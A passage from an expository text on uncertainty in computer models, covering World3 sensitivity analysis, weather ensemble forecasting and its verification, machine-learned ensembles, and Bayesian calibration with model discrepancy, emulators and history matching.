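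An uncertainty band from this study would cover only errors in the inputs. World3 has no separate sector for renewable resources, and Heath and colleagues say that this omission makes a collapse almost certain. The stable trend may therefore reflect the equations more than the world. Heath and colleagues also say that merging so many things into single variables could cause larger errors than the parameters do. By 2017 the real population was about 11% above the standard run, and so even further above the sampled median. Remaining resources were also well above the standard run.

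Later work on the model has continued to present single curves. Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted the parameters of a 2005 version of World3 to fit recent data. The refitted model still projects overshoot and collapse, with higher and slightly later peaks. Bardi (2025), in *Are we on the Edge of Collapse*, first calls models "qualitative illustrations of what the future could be", then uses the refitted curve to ask whether a collapse is close. Readers made the same shift from pattern to forecast in 1972, and presenting a single curve makes that shift easy.

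### Which inputs cause the spread

Sampling shows how far the results spread, and sensitivity analysis identifies which inputs cause most of that spread. *The future of sensitivity analysis* gives several uses for it, including finding inputs that a modeller can safely hold constant and deciding where new data would reduce the uncertainty most.

The simplest method is to change one input at a time and keep the rest at their best estimates. This misses interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Suppose the health department wants to project infections instead of reported cases, and knows only that between 5% and 50% of infections are reported. With a growth rate of 0.10 and a reported share of 27.5%, the middle of that range, the model gives 147,000 infections on day 60. Raising only the growth rate to 0.12 adds 340,000, and lowering only the reported share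 to 10% adds 257,000. Adding both increases to the original projection gives about 744,000 infections, but running the model with both changes gives 1.34 million because the two effects multiply.

The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol introduced a way to measure such effects in the early 1990s. It divides the variance of the output, which is the square of its standard deviation, among the inputs and their interactions. For an output Y and an input xᵢ, the first-order index is:

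Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

The term E[Y | xᵢ] is the average output when xᵢ has a particular value and all the other inputs vary. The index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone found out the true value of xᵢ. The total index, which Toshimitsu Homma and Andrea Saltelli added in 1996, also counts every interaction that involves xᵢ:

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

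This is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if someone found out the true value of everything except xᵢ.

In the infection example, with every reported share from 5% to 50% equally likely, the first-order index is 0.59 for the growth rate and 0.10 for the reported share. The remaining 0.31 comes from their interaction. The total indices are 0.90 and 0.41, which add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction. If the department learned the exact growth rate, 41% of the variance would remain, even though the reported share's first-order index is only 0.10. An input is therefore safe to fix only if its total index, not just its first-order index, is close to zero.

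The indices also depend on how the modeller measures the output. If the department analyses the logarithm of the number of infections, the two effects add instead of multiplying, so the interaction disappears. The growth rate then accounts for 81% of the variance and the reported share for 19%. The standard formulas assume independent inputs, so correlated inputs need other methods.

A common design for estimating the indices needs N(k + 2) model runs for k inputs, where N is often 1,000 or more. With N at 1,000, the 350 parameters of the American energy model would require 352,000 runs. *Near-Term Emission Targets Need Immediate Attention in the USA* uses the Morris method, which needs fewer runs. It also changes one input at a time, but does so from many starting points. The average size of the effects shows how influential an input is. If the effects differ greatly between starting points,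 the input's effect is nonlinear or depends on other inputs. Ten starting points would take about 3,500 runs. Another option is to replace the slow model with an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of it.

Variance decomposition is easier for some models than for others. *Generalized modeling of empirical social-ecological systems* (2015) reports that it was quick for a model of the Baltic Sea cod fishery with over 100 parameters, because the model's mathematical form removes the need to run a full simulation for each draw of parameter values. Jochaud Du Plessix and colleagues used both screening and variance decomposition on World3, and they say modern computing power made this possible.

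### What modellers do in practice

Changing one input at a time remains common. In a 2019 review, Saltelli and colleagues examined highly cited papers from many fields that contained a sensitivity or uncertainty analysis. They found that 42% failed to explore the possible combinations of inputs properly, typically because they changed only one input at a time.

Saltelli and Paola Annoni had explained in 2010 how much changing one input at a time leaves out. If each of two inputs can vary between −1 and 1, the possible combinations fill a square, and changing one input at a time from the centre never leaves the circle inside it, which covers 79% of the area. With ten inputs, the equivalent of the circle fills only 0.25% of the space. Nearly all the combinations in which several inputs are far from their best estimates lie outside it, including the kind that removed the collapse from World3.

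*Toward Sustainable Rare Earth Element Production* (2025) found the same practice in studies of the costs and environmental effects of producing rare earth metals. Most studies changed individual parameters, typically by 20% either way, without establishing a realistic range for each. Only 3 of the 16 cost studies varied several inputs together. The other 13 could show which parameters affected the result most when changed alone, but not how likely a project was to make a profit.

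## Weather ensembles and how a stated range is checked, from 1992

In the outbreak example, a starting count that is 20% too high makes the projection for day 60 also 20% too high. In a weather model, an error in the starting state grows until the forecast is no better than a guess. Since 1992, European and American forecasters have therefore run each forecast many times from slightly different starting states and used the spread of the results as a range. They can compare that range with the actual weather within days, and have done so thousands of times.

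### Why a single forecast goes wrong

In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, Lorenz (1963) studied a model with only three equations describing a layer of fluid heated from below. The equations contain no randomness, but runs that started from almost identical states eventually became very different.

Lorenz explained this with a simpler rule. Each step doubles a number between 0 and 1 and, if the number was above one half, subtracts the result from 2. After twelve steps, 0.2000 becomes 0.80 and 0.2001 becomes 0.39. The gap doubles at every step, so measuring the starting number ten times more accurately delays the divergence by only three or four steps.

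The 1963 paper left open whether the limit for the real atmosphere was a few days or a few centuries. Lorenz (1975) returned to the question in *Climatic Predictability*, drawing on large models of the atmosphere in which small errors double every two to four days. Even perfect large-scale observations would not help much, because air movements too small for a model to represent would cause errors of about 1 °C and 1 metre per second within a day or so, and those errors would then double every three days. Lorenz concluded that nobody could forecast day-to-day weather more than a few weeks ahead.

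That limit is an average, and errors sometimes grow much faster. Palmer (2018), in *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*, cites the October 1987 storm over southern England, which forecasters failed to predict even hours ahead. Many researchers at the time wanted to keep the single forecast and add an estimate of its likely accuracy. Palmer, who helped to develop the European ensemble, objected that this would not have helped in 1987, because people would have learned only that the forecast of a fairly calm day was doubtful, not that hurricane-force gusts were possible.

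### How forecasters make the members

Each run in an ensemble is called a member. The British Met Office had been combining seven runs into monthly forecasts since 1985, starting them 12 hours apart. Staggered starts don't work well for forecasts of a few days, because the oldest runs are already out of date. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) tried adding random noise to the starting state instead, but the model smoothed the noise away and the members stayed too similar.

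To create its ensemble, ECMWF looked for the errors in the starting state that would grow fastest. For small errors and short periods, a matrix A describes how the model turns a starting error e into a later error Ae. The fastest-growing errors, called singular vectors, are the leading eigenvectors of AᵀA. ECMWF added combinations of them to its best estimate of the current atmosphere. Buizza and Richardson's *25 years of ensemble forecasting at ECMWF* reports that the first operational version, in late 1992, had 33 members and ran three days a week. The ensemble has had 51 members since 1996.

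The US National Meteorological Center used a method called breeding, in which its scientists added a small disturbance to a run, let it grow, scaled it back to its original size and repeated this, so that fast-growing patterns came to dominate. From 7 December 1992 the center combined these runs with others from the previous two days, for a total of 14 forecasts.

Some meteorologists thought the computing time would be better spent on the best possible single forecast. Tracton and Kalnay (1993), in *Operational Ensemble Prediction at the National Meteorological Center*, tested how much accuracy the American center would lose by using a coarser model to free computing time for an ensemble. They reran 39 forecasts with the grid spacing doubled from 105 to 210 kilometres after day five, which made the model about nine times faster. The average forecast for days six to ten was almost exactly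 as accurate as before. The center could therefore run the extra ensemble members without a larger computer.

Palmer reports that the early European ensemble, which varied only the starting states, had too little spread by day seven outside the tropics and by day three within them. Larger initial disturbances would have corrected the spread at day seven but made it too wide on the first days, so the ensemble also had to allow for errors in the model itself.

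A weather model cannot represent individual clouds or gusts, so it uses approximate formulas for their combined effect on each grid cell. From 1998, ECMWF multiplied that effect by a random factor that varied across the map and over time. If the formulas gave a warming of 1 °C in a cell, one ensemble member might use 1.2 °C and another 0.8 °C. Palmer says a later version of this scheme improved probability forecasts in the tropics by about four days. The alternative was to give each member different parameter values, but Palmer considered this inadequate because it leaves the formulas unchanged.

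ECMWF has since moved some way towards that alternative. ECMWF's *Improving the physical consistency of ensemble forecasts by using SPP* describes a scheme, planned for November 2024, that puts the random changes inside the individual formulas, closer to where the errors arise. In May 2026 ECMWF also stopped treating its most detailed single forecast as a separate product. It now calls that forecast the ensemble's "control", the member without disturbances.

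### Checking a range against outcomes

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a stated range is accurate. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and it stays dry, the forecast may still have been right, so forecasters pool many cases when they check.

The simplest check is coverage, which is how often an ensemble's full range contains the outcome. Even a reliable ensemble's range should miss some outcomes. If the members and the outcome come from the same distribution, the outcome is equally likely to take any place when they are sorted by value. With nine members there are ten places, two of them outside the range, so the outcome should fall outside it 20% of the time. With 51 members, the figure is about 4%.

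A rank histogram counts how often the outcome falls in each position among the ensemble's sorted forecasts. Ideally, the histogram is flat. A U shape, with outcomes piled up at both ends, usually means the ensemble is too narrow. A hump in the middle suggests that the ensemble is too wide, and a tilt suggests that its forecasts are too high or too low on average.

But *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* warns that unreliable ensembles can also give a flat histogram. Suppose a third of the forecasts are too warm by half a standard deviation, a third are too cold by the same amount, and the rest have the right centre but are 30% too wide. The errors nearly cancel, so the histogram is almost flat. Sorting the cases by season or region can reveal such errors.

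A reliability diagram compares forecast probabilities with how often the event happened. The forecaster collects all the days with, say, an 80% chance of rain, finds the share on which it rained, and does the same for every other probability. Plotted against the forecast probabilities, these shares should lie on the diagonal. In an overconfident system, it might rain on only 65% of the "80%" days and on 30% of the "10%" days. However, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecast of 30% every day is perfectly reliable but useless for planning. Buizza and Richardson say that a good ensemble is as sharp, or narrow, as it can be while remaining reliable.

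Another check compares the spread of the members with the error of their average:

spread–error ratio = √((M+1)/M) × spread / error

Here M is the number of members, the spread is their typical standard deviation and the error is the root-mean-square error of the ensemble average. The square root corrects for the small number of members, and adds about 5% with nine members and 1% with 50. The ratio should be 1. Checking this also takes many cases, because the outcome can land near the average by chance even when the spread is wide.

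### The continuous ranked probability score

Forecasters also want a single number that rewards both accuracy and a suitable spread. The usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. If F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most x, and y is the actual outcome, then:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

The term 1[x ≥ y] is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. For an ensemble with members x₁ to x_M, this becomes:

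CRPS = (1/M) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

Lower scores are better. The first part of the score is the average distance from the members to the outcome. The second part lowers the score as the members spread out. Without it, a forecaster would get the best score by making every member the same. For a single forecast, the score is the absolute error.

Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 18, 20 or 22 °C. A wide ensemble has members at those values, and a narrow one has members at 19.5, 20 and 20.5 °C. If the outcome is 22 °C, the wide ensemble's members are 2 °C away on average. Subtracting the spread credit of 16/18, or 0.89, gives a score of 1.11.

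| Outcome | Wide ensemble | Narrow ensemble | Single forecast of 20 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 °C | 1.11 | 1.78 | 2.00 |
| 20 °C | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| 22 °C | 1.11 | 1.78 | 2.00 |
| Average | 0.89 | 1.22 | 1.33 |

The single forecast scores best when the temperature is 20 °C but has the worst average score. In general, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probabilities they actually believe.

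To compare forecasts across places and seasons, forecasters divide the score by that of a simple reference, such as the usual weather for the date, and subtract the result from 1. Buizza and Richardson found that, by this measure, ECMWF's five-day forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns in 2017 were as good as its three-day forecasts in 2001.

### Overconfident ensembles and their correction

An ensemble's members might typically differ from their average by 1 °C, while the real temperature typically differs from it by 2 °C. If the errors follow a bell curve, a range labelled 95% would then contain only about 67% of outcomes. With nine members, nearly half the outcomes would fall outside the whole ensemble, instead of the fifth expected if the two spreads matched.

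Real ensembles have had too little spread for decades. Palmer compares forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns from three centres in 2016. Spread and error matched closely at ECMWF, but the error exceeded the spread at the British and American centres, neither of which used singular vectors. ECMWF's ensemble also became much too narrow when the centre ran it without them, which suggests that this was not a coincidence.

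Forecasters can use past errors to correct such faults. If recent forecasts were 1 °C too warm on average and had half the spread they needed, the forecaster lowers the ensemble average by 1 °C and doubles each member's distance from it. Members at 19, 20 and 21 °C become 17, 19 and 21 °C. Statisticians estimate the two adjustments by regression on past forecasts and outcomes. ECMWF also reruns its current model on the past 20 years of weather to obtain past errors for a model that may be only months old.

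Correcting the forecast for each place and day separately can lose the relationships between them. A river forecaster needs to know whether heavy rain will fall on two valleys at once, and separate ranges for each valley do not show that. *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling* (2013) presents a method that keeps the ensemble members in their original order at each place after the correction. A member that was the wettest in both valleys before the correction is still the wettest in both afterwards.

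Multiplying every range by the same factor also makes no distinction between easy and difficult days to forecast. *Xaurora* (2026) explains that an ensemble can have an average ratio of 1 and still give ranges that are too narrow in some situations and too wide in others. It recommends grouping forecasts by their spread and checking the error in each group.

### Ensembles from machine-learned models

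Machine-learned weather models are neural networks that developers train on decades of past weather instead of programming in the physics. The early ones made accurate single forecasts but poor ensembles. Developers trained them to minimise squared error, which favours a smooth average of the possible outcomes. Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, explain that this smoothing makes an ensemble's forecasts too similar to each other.

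ECMWF trained AIFS ENS, its machine-learned ensemble, using a version of the CRPS as the target. During training, the network makes two forecasts from the same past state, each with different random noise. The training program scores the pair against the weather that followed and adjusts the network to improve the score. After many repetitions, the network turns noise into a realistic variety of forecasts, and each new random seed produces another ensemble member.

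ECMWF put the system into operation on 1 July 2025, with 51 members, alongside its physics-based ensemble (ECMWF, 2025). In tests on a year of forecasts, Lang and Magnusson found that it improved on the physics-based ensemble by up to 25%. Near the ground, it was better at forecasting temperature but worse at forecasting wind. When Storm Hans brought up to 446 millimetres of rain in a day to the Alps in April 2025, it underestimated the heaviest rain by more than the physics-based ensemble did, probably in part because its grid is coarser.

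AIFS ENS has too much spread for several quantities higher in the atmosphere, which is an unusual fault. Lang and Magnusson suggest this happens because it starts from disturbances sized for the physics-based model, which has larger errors.

Other recent systems come close to the ideal ratio. *Sonny-ENS* (2026) reports an average of 0.99 over the first ten days in tests on both 2020 and 2022. The system in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) gives too narrow a range for the current weather, with ratios of 0.43 to 0.68, but averages 0.92 to 0.97 over days one to ten. Its rank histograms are also nearly flat. On day ten, the two end places together hold 4.6% to 5.2% of the outcomes, against an ideal of 4%.

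An ensemble's spread can be about right at single places but wrong for the average over a larger area. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) makes ensembles by slightly changing a trained network's internal numbers for each member. The spread was about right at individual grid points, but for the average over the whole grid ten days ahead, one version had 3.2 times the correct spread. Each member used the same altered numbers everywhere, so its whole map shifted together. A range for an average or total should therefore be checked directly.

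Machine-learned models also depend on the kind of data they were trained on. In 2026, ECMWF improved its estimate of the current atmosphere, which AIFS uses as its starting state. ECMWF (2026) reports that this more accurate start made AIFS forecasts significantly worse until its scientists retrained the model. They introduced the retrained ensemble and the new starting states together on 12 May. A good record of past ranges is therefore weaker evidence after the forecasting system changes.

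The main advantage of these models is that they need less computing than physics-based ones. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) now runs a 31-member machine-learned ensemble. Carrier Management (2026) reports that it needs 9% of the computing of NOAA's physics-based ensemble and gives useful forecasts 18 to 24 hours further ahead. NOAA also combines the two into a 62-member ensemble, which *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* describes as consistently better than either alone.

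Ensemble members that take less computing time help most with rare events, because forecasters can run more of them. If a flood has a 1% chance of happening, there is a 60% chance that none of 50 members will show it. With 1,000 members, about ten should. Forecasters can also rerun many more past seasons to check their ranges. But adding members does not correct an error they all share, for example if the model cannot produce 446 millimetres of rain in a day.

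### Why nobody can check a range for 2100 this way

If one group's 95% ranges contain 95% of outcomes and another's contain only 80%, ten independent forecasts may not be enough to tell them apart. The overconfident group has an 11% chance of no misses, and the reliable group has a 40% chance of at least one. After 100 forecasts, the difference is usually clear, with about 20 misses against 5. A weather centre can collect that many cases in a year or two, even allowing for the similarity of consecutive days, whereas a projection for 2100 has only one outcome, more than 70 years away.

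Weather forecasts and climate projections also answer different questions. Lorenz distinguished predicting how the climate will develop from predicting how it would respond to a given change, such as a doubling of carbon dioxide. Most projections for 2100 are of the second kind. They depend little on today's exact weather, but errors in the model's formulas can affect them a great deal.

Reliable weather forecasts are therefore weak evidence that a range for 2100 is reliable. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) describes a machine-learned climate model whose ratio of spread to error is within 4% of 1 from day three, but that check used weather forecasts of up to ten days. Palmer notes that even over a single season, many rainfall forecasts are far from reliable, apparently because of errors in the models rather than in the observations. He advises caution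 about regional rainfall projections for the same reason. For the longer term, climate scientists have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how well a model reproduces the past climate and how far it differs from other models.

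## Fitting a model to data while allowing for its errors, from 1992

Modellers can compare a model with the past, although they can't yet check a range for 2100 against outcomes. Most of them also use past observations to calibrate the model, adjusting its parameters until the output matches the data. Calibration traditionally produced a single set of parameter values, which modellers then used as if it were correct. Since 1992, hydrologists and statisticians have developed methods that keep many sets of values and allow for errors in the model itself.

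### Why one best fit is not enough

Modellers usually calibrate a model by choosing the parameters that minimise the sum of the squared differences between its output and the observations. Suppose the health department in the outbreak example uses this method to estimate the number of people infected on day 0 and the share of infections that are reported. A start of 1,000 infections with 10% reported gives 100 cases, and so does a start of 200 infections with 50% reported. With the same growth rate, both pairs of values give identical case counts on every later day, so the department cannot tell from case counts alone which pair is right.

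A fitting program will still return one pair of values, perhaps the pair nearest to where its search began. In the town of 30,000 people, the exponential curve for infections exceeds the town's population on day 34 with the first pair and on day 50 with the second. In large models the fits are rarely identical, but many different settings can fit almost equally well, a problem hydrologists call equifinality.

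### GLUE and its informal likelihoods

In 1992 the hydrologists Keith Beven and Andrew Binley published a method that keeps all the parameter sets that fit the data acceptably. They called it generalised likelihood uncertainty estimation, or GLUE, and tried it on a model of rainfall runoff in a small Welsh river basin. The modeller draws many parameter sets at random from wide ranges, runs the model with each, and scores how well it reproduces past river flow. The modeller then discards the sets that score below a threshold and weights each remaining set's projection by its score. The weighted quantiles of these projections give the uncertainty range.

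In standard statistics, the weight would be the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data if those parameter values were correct. Calculating it requires an explicit assumption about the errors. GLUE also allows informal likelihoods, which can be any sensible score of how well the model fits the data. A common one is the share of the variation in river flow that the model reproduces.

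The two approaches can give very different weights. Suppose setting A reproduces 90% of the variation and setting B reproduces 80%. GLUE gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.8, so both count almost equally. But B's squared errors are twice as large as A's, and if the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a formal calculation with 100 observations makes A about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) times as likely as B.

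Pietro Mantovan and Ezio Todini objected in 2006 that informal scores do not respond to added data as probabilities should. In this example, the weights stay at 0.9 and 0.8 whether there are 100 observations or 10,000. The modeller also chooses the score and the threshold, so nothing ensures that a range labelled 95% contains 95% of outcomes. In 2008 Jery Stedinger and colleagues applied GLUE to a simple problem with a known answer. They got wrong ranges with the usual informal scores and the right ones with a formal likelihood.

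Beven and other defenders of GLUE replied that the formal calculation greatly understates the uncertainty for real rivers. If a river model's prediction is too low today, it will probably be too low tomorrow, so 100 daily observations contain much less information than 100 independent ones. This is a good reason to distrust odds of a quadrillion to one, but it doesn't justify any particular informal score. The alternative to an informal score is to describe the model's errors explicitly in a formal likelihood.

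### The Kennedy–O'Hagan equation

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, did this with a method that they demonstrated on data from a radiation release at Tomsk in Russia. They relate each observation z to the model as follows:

zᵢ = ρ·η(xᵢ, θ) + δ(xᵢ) + εᵢ

Here xᵢ is the known conditions of observation i, such as its place and time, and θ is the unknown parameters. The model's output is η(xᵢ, θ). The scale factor ρ corrects a model that is too high or too low by a constant proportion. Sung and Tuo's *A review on computer model calibration* reports that most later researchers set ρ to 1, which leaves it out. The term δ(xᵢ) is the model discrepancy, the gap between the model and reality that remains at the best parameter values, and εᵢ is the measurement error.

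Wilkinson, in *Bayesian Calibration of Expensive Multivariate Computer Experiments*, explains why measurement error and model discrepancy need separate terms. Measurement errors are usually independent of each other, and their size is often known from the instrument, whereas discrepancies at nearby times or places tend to be similar. Some modellers leave out the discrepancy term, δ, and assume larger measurement errors instead, but this treats a persistent fault in the model as if it would average out as observations accumulate, the way independent errors do.

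Nobody knows the shape of δ in advance, so Kennedy and O'Hagan describe it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves. The curve's values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution, and values at nearby points are strongly correlated. A common formula for the correlation between the values at x and x′ is exp(−γ(x − x′)²), where a larger γ allows the curve to bend more quickly.

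The analyst also gives θ a prior distribution, which expresses what is known about the parameters before the data are considered. Bayes' rule combines the priors with the observations to produce a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of parameter values and discrepancy curve.

### Emulators

These calculations need the model's output at thousands of parameter settings, which is easy to get from the outbreak formula but not from a climate model. Wilkinson calibrated two parameters of a climate model against 57 observations of atmospheric carbon dioxide, using only 47 runs of the model. Each run took about two weeks, so ten thousand would have taken nearly 400 years of computing time.

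Modellers therefore replace the slow model with an emulator. They run the model at a few dozen or a few hundred well-spread settings, fit the emulator to the results and use it to predict the output at all other settings. Kennedy and O'Hagan used a second Gaussian process as the emulator because it also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.

Suppose that before any runs, a modeller expects the output to be about 340 parts per million of carbon dioxide, with a standard deviation of 10. The first run gives 348. At a nearby setting whose output has a correlation of 0.6 with that run, the prediction moves 60% of the way from 340 to 348, which is 344.8. Its standard deviation falls to 10 × √(1 − 0.6²), or 8. At the setting used for the run, the prediction is 348 with no uncertainty. At a very distant setting, it is still 340 with a standard deviation of 10.

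With many runs, the formulas are:

mean = m + kᵀK⁻¹(y − m)

variance = σ² − kᵀK⁻¹k

The vector y holds the outputs of the runs, and m and σ² are the expected value and variance of the output before the runs. The matrix K holds the covariances (correlations multiplied by σ²) among the runs, and k holds those between the runs and the new setting.

Inverting K is the step that takes the most computing, and the amount grows with the cube of the number of runs, so doubling the runs multiplies it by eight. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (Collins, Huerta and colleagues, 2026) compares Gaussian processes with emulators that need less computing because they add up simple functions of the inputs. These emulators are often about as accurate, but many of them assume the same leftover error everywhere, while a Gaussian process becomes less certain further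 from the runs. The review leaves out neural networks that estimate their own uncertainty because those estimates are still less reliable in many practical settings.

*Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (Ranftl, Rolf and colleagues, 2026) reports that a good emulator makes uncertainty calculations practical even for models of living tissue, which can take weeks to run once. But an emulator can only be as accurate as the model it imitates. Its stated uncertainty covers only its error in imitating the model, so δ is still needed to account for the difference between the model and reality.

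### From the pieces to a prediction range

To make a prediction range, the computer draws a set of parameter values and a discrepancy curve together from the posterior distribution. It calculates the model's output for the new conditions, adding a random emulator error if it uses an emulator, and then adds the discrepancy. If the range is for a future measurement, it also adds a random measurement error. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the results form the range, as in parameter sampling.

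Suppose the parameters contribute a standard deviation of 6 units, the emulator 2, the discrepancy 9 and the measurement 2. If all four are independent, the total standard deviation is √(36 + 4 + 81 + 4), or 11.2. Without the discrepancy it would be 6.6. The tools that applied mathematicians have developed for such calculations leave out structural uncertainty, according to *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016). In this example, they would give a range only about 60% as wide as it should be.

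Errors in the parameters are rarely independent of the discrepancy. If a parameter value makes the output too high, the discrepancy has to be negative for output plus discrepancy to match the data. The computer therefore samples the parameters and the discrepancy jointly.

### The simple machine

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, showed with a very small example what happens when modellers ignore discrepancy. A machine turns effort x into work. The model is a straight line, work = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency without friction. The true value of β is 0.65, but the real machine loses some work to friction:

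real work = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

At an effort of 4, the real machine does 2.17 units of work instead of the ideal 2.6. An analyst who doesn't know about the friction measures the work at various efforts, with some random error, and fits the line. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives the results for efforts between 0.1 and 4:

| Observations | Estimate of β | Standard deviation | Distance from 0.65 |
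|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 | 3.0 standard deviations |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 | 4.7 standard deviations |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 | 6.6 standard deviations |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0 | – |

With more data, the analyst becomes more certain of a wrong value, which depends on the range of efforts measured. With unlimited data, the estimate is 0.605 for efforts up to 2, where friction matters less, and 0.529 for efforts between 2 and 6. In the lower range, a sample of 31 observations happened to give 0.656, almost exactly right, but a sample of 91 gave 0.611. *Estimating systematic errors in Bayesian inversion using transport maps* (2025) repeats the experiment and also finds that more measurements cannot make up for a wrong model.

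The predictions are also wrong. With 91 observations, the 95% range for the average work at an effort of 6 is about 3.29 to 3.57, but the machine does 3.0. Using the true efficiency in this model would give an even worse prediction of 0.65 × 6 = 3.9. The fitted β predicts better because it partly accounts for friction, but that also means it is no longer a measurement of efficiency. Wilkinson makes the same point about ocean models, where the viscosity of water measured in a laboratory may give poorer predictions than a fitted value.

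O'Hagan's other example is closer to a typical projection. An object in a hot medium heats up and then cools as the medium cools, and the model's formula for this is slightly wrong. Fitted to 91 observations from the early heating phase, the model projects a peak temperature of 19.4, with a standard deviation of 1.6, but the real peak is 12.2. Even when the observations continue well past the peak, the estimate is 11.85 with a standard deviation of 0.08, which is four standard deviations too low.

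When O'Hagan adds a Gaussian-process discrepancy to the simple machine, the range for β becomes much wider and no longer closes in on a wrong value, but it still misses the true efficiency of 0.65. Predictions at an effort of 1.5, inside the range of the data, are now correct and improve with more observations.

### Why parameters and discrepancy are hard to tell apart

The data show only the sum of the model's output and the discrepancy. At an effort of 4, an efficiency of 0.65 gives an output of 2.6, and a discrepancy of −0.43 lowers it to the real value of 2.17. An efficiency of 0.50 gives 2.0, and a discrepancy of +0.17 raises it to the same value. The same is possible at every effort, so every value of β has a discrepancy curve that makes it fit perfectly. Statisticians call such a problem unidentifiable. Unlimited data would determine the real curve within the measured range, but not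 how to divide it between the model's output and the discrepancy.

The division therefore depends on the priors. Under a standard Gaussian process, positive and negative discrepancies are equally likely, but friction can only reduce the work. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency only when they used this kind of knowledge, requiring the discrepancy to be zero and flat at zero effort and to be falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. An engineer could justify these conditions for a machine, but few people could say with the same confidence which way the errors go in a model of the climate or the economy.

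Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, tried to separate the two terms with a simpler assumption. They split the total gap into a part caused by wrong parameter values and a part that would remain at the true values. The parameters become identifiable if the analyst states the average of the remaining part in advance, but the accuracy of the estimates depends on that assumption. Li and Xiong suggest an average of zero when nothing better is known. For the simple machine, assuming an average of zero over efforts from 0 to 4 would give an efficiency of about 0.57, hardly better than ignoring the discrepancy. The analyst can also apply the assumption only where the model is known to be more accurate. Applying it only to efforts below 0.5 would give about 0.64.

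A test in nuclear physics shows the same difficulty in a model with five parameters. *Bayesian model-data comparison incorporating theoretical uncertainties* (2025) uses artificial data, so the true values are known, and reports that estimates were closer to those values overall with a discrepancy term than without one. But one parameter had no effect on the data, so the calibration should have left its distribution unchanged. Instead, the calibration favoured particular values, possibly because the discrepancy was too flexible to separate from the parameters.

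### Predictions outside the data

A Gaussian process helps little outside the range of the data, where most projections lie. Far from the data, its best estimate of the discrepancy returns to the value assumed beforehand, usually zero, so the prediction is just the model's output. In O'Hagan's example with data up to an effort of 4, the predicted range at an effort of 6 is wide enough to include the true value, but the predictions get worse as the effort increases. At an effort of 20, the real machine does 6.5 units of work, while the model with the correct efficiency gives 13.

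Portone, White and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty*, give an example without a discrepancy term. They fit a straight line to 100 accurate measurements of a slightly curved relationship, for x between 0 and 2. At x = 4, the line gives about 7.0, with a 95% range of roughly 0.1 either way, but the true value is 13. A user could not tell from the width of the range that the prediction is wrong.

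They remedy this by putting the correction inside the model's equations, at the assumption that may be wrong. Here they add a term c·x^α and treat both c and α as uncertain. The correction can then obey known physics, such as conservation of mass, and it affects every output of the model, including ones nobody can measure. *Embedded Model Error Representation for Bayesian Model Calibration* (2018) also places the error inside the model, after showing that ordinary calibration gives ever narrower uncertainty bands that don't account for the gap between model and data.

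Portone and colleagues then treat the whole correction as a single input in a Sobol analysis. The index measures how much of a prediction's variance comes from doubt about that assumption, compared with doubt about ordinary parameters. Modellers can calculate it before they have any data, which helps them decide which part of the model to improve. The index depends on how wide a range they give the correction, and it cannot include an assumption they haven't thought to question.

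Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming (2025), in *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models*, suggest measuring part of the discrepancy, which they call internal discrepancy, by experimenting on the model. Modellers can let fixed parameters drift over time, add noise at each step or use a finer grid, and see how much the output changes. In the outbreak, the department could start with a growth rate of 0.10 and let it shift at random every ten days, by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.01. The middle 95% of the results on day 60 would run from about 9,400 to 173,000 cases, even though the starting rate is known exactly.

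External discrepancy is the model error that such experiments cannot measure, including error from processes that nobody knows are missing. Goldstein and colleagues estimate it by expert judgement, partly by asking how the output would change in an imagined better version of the model. Such judgements are open to dispute, but leaving the term out amounts to judging that it is zero. They consider even adding a flat 10% error to every statement about the real world "far better than ignoring discrepancy altogether".

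### History matching

Bayesian calibration always produces a posterior distribution, even if no parameter setting fits the data well. History matching asks only which settings the data rule out. For one observation z, the implausibility of a setting θ is:

I(θ) = |z − E[η(θ)]| / √(V_emulator + V_discrepancy + V_measurement)

The numerator is the distance between the observation and the emulator's prediction, and the denominator is the combined standard deviation of the three sources of error. Sung and Tuo give a squared version for many observations at once, and say that the right cutoff depends on the problem. For a single observation, a common choice is 3, because at least 95% of any distribution with a single peak lies within three standard deviations of its mean.

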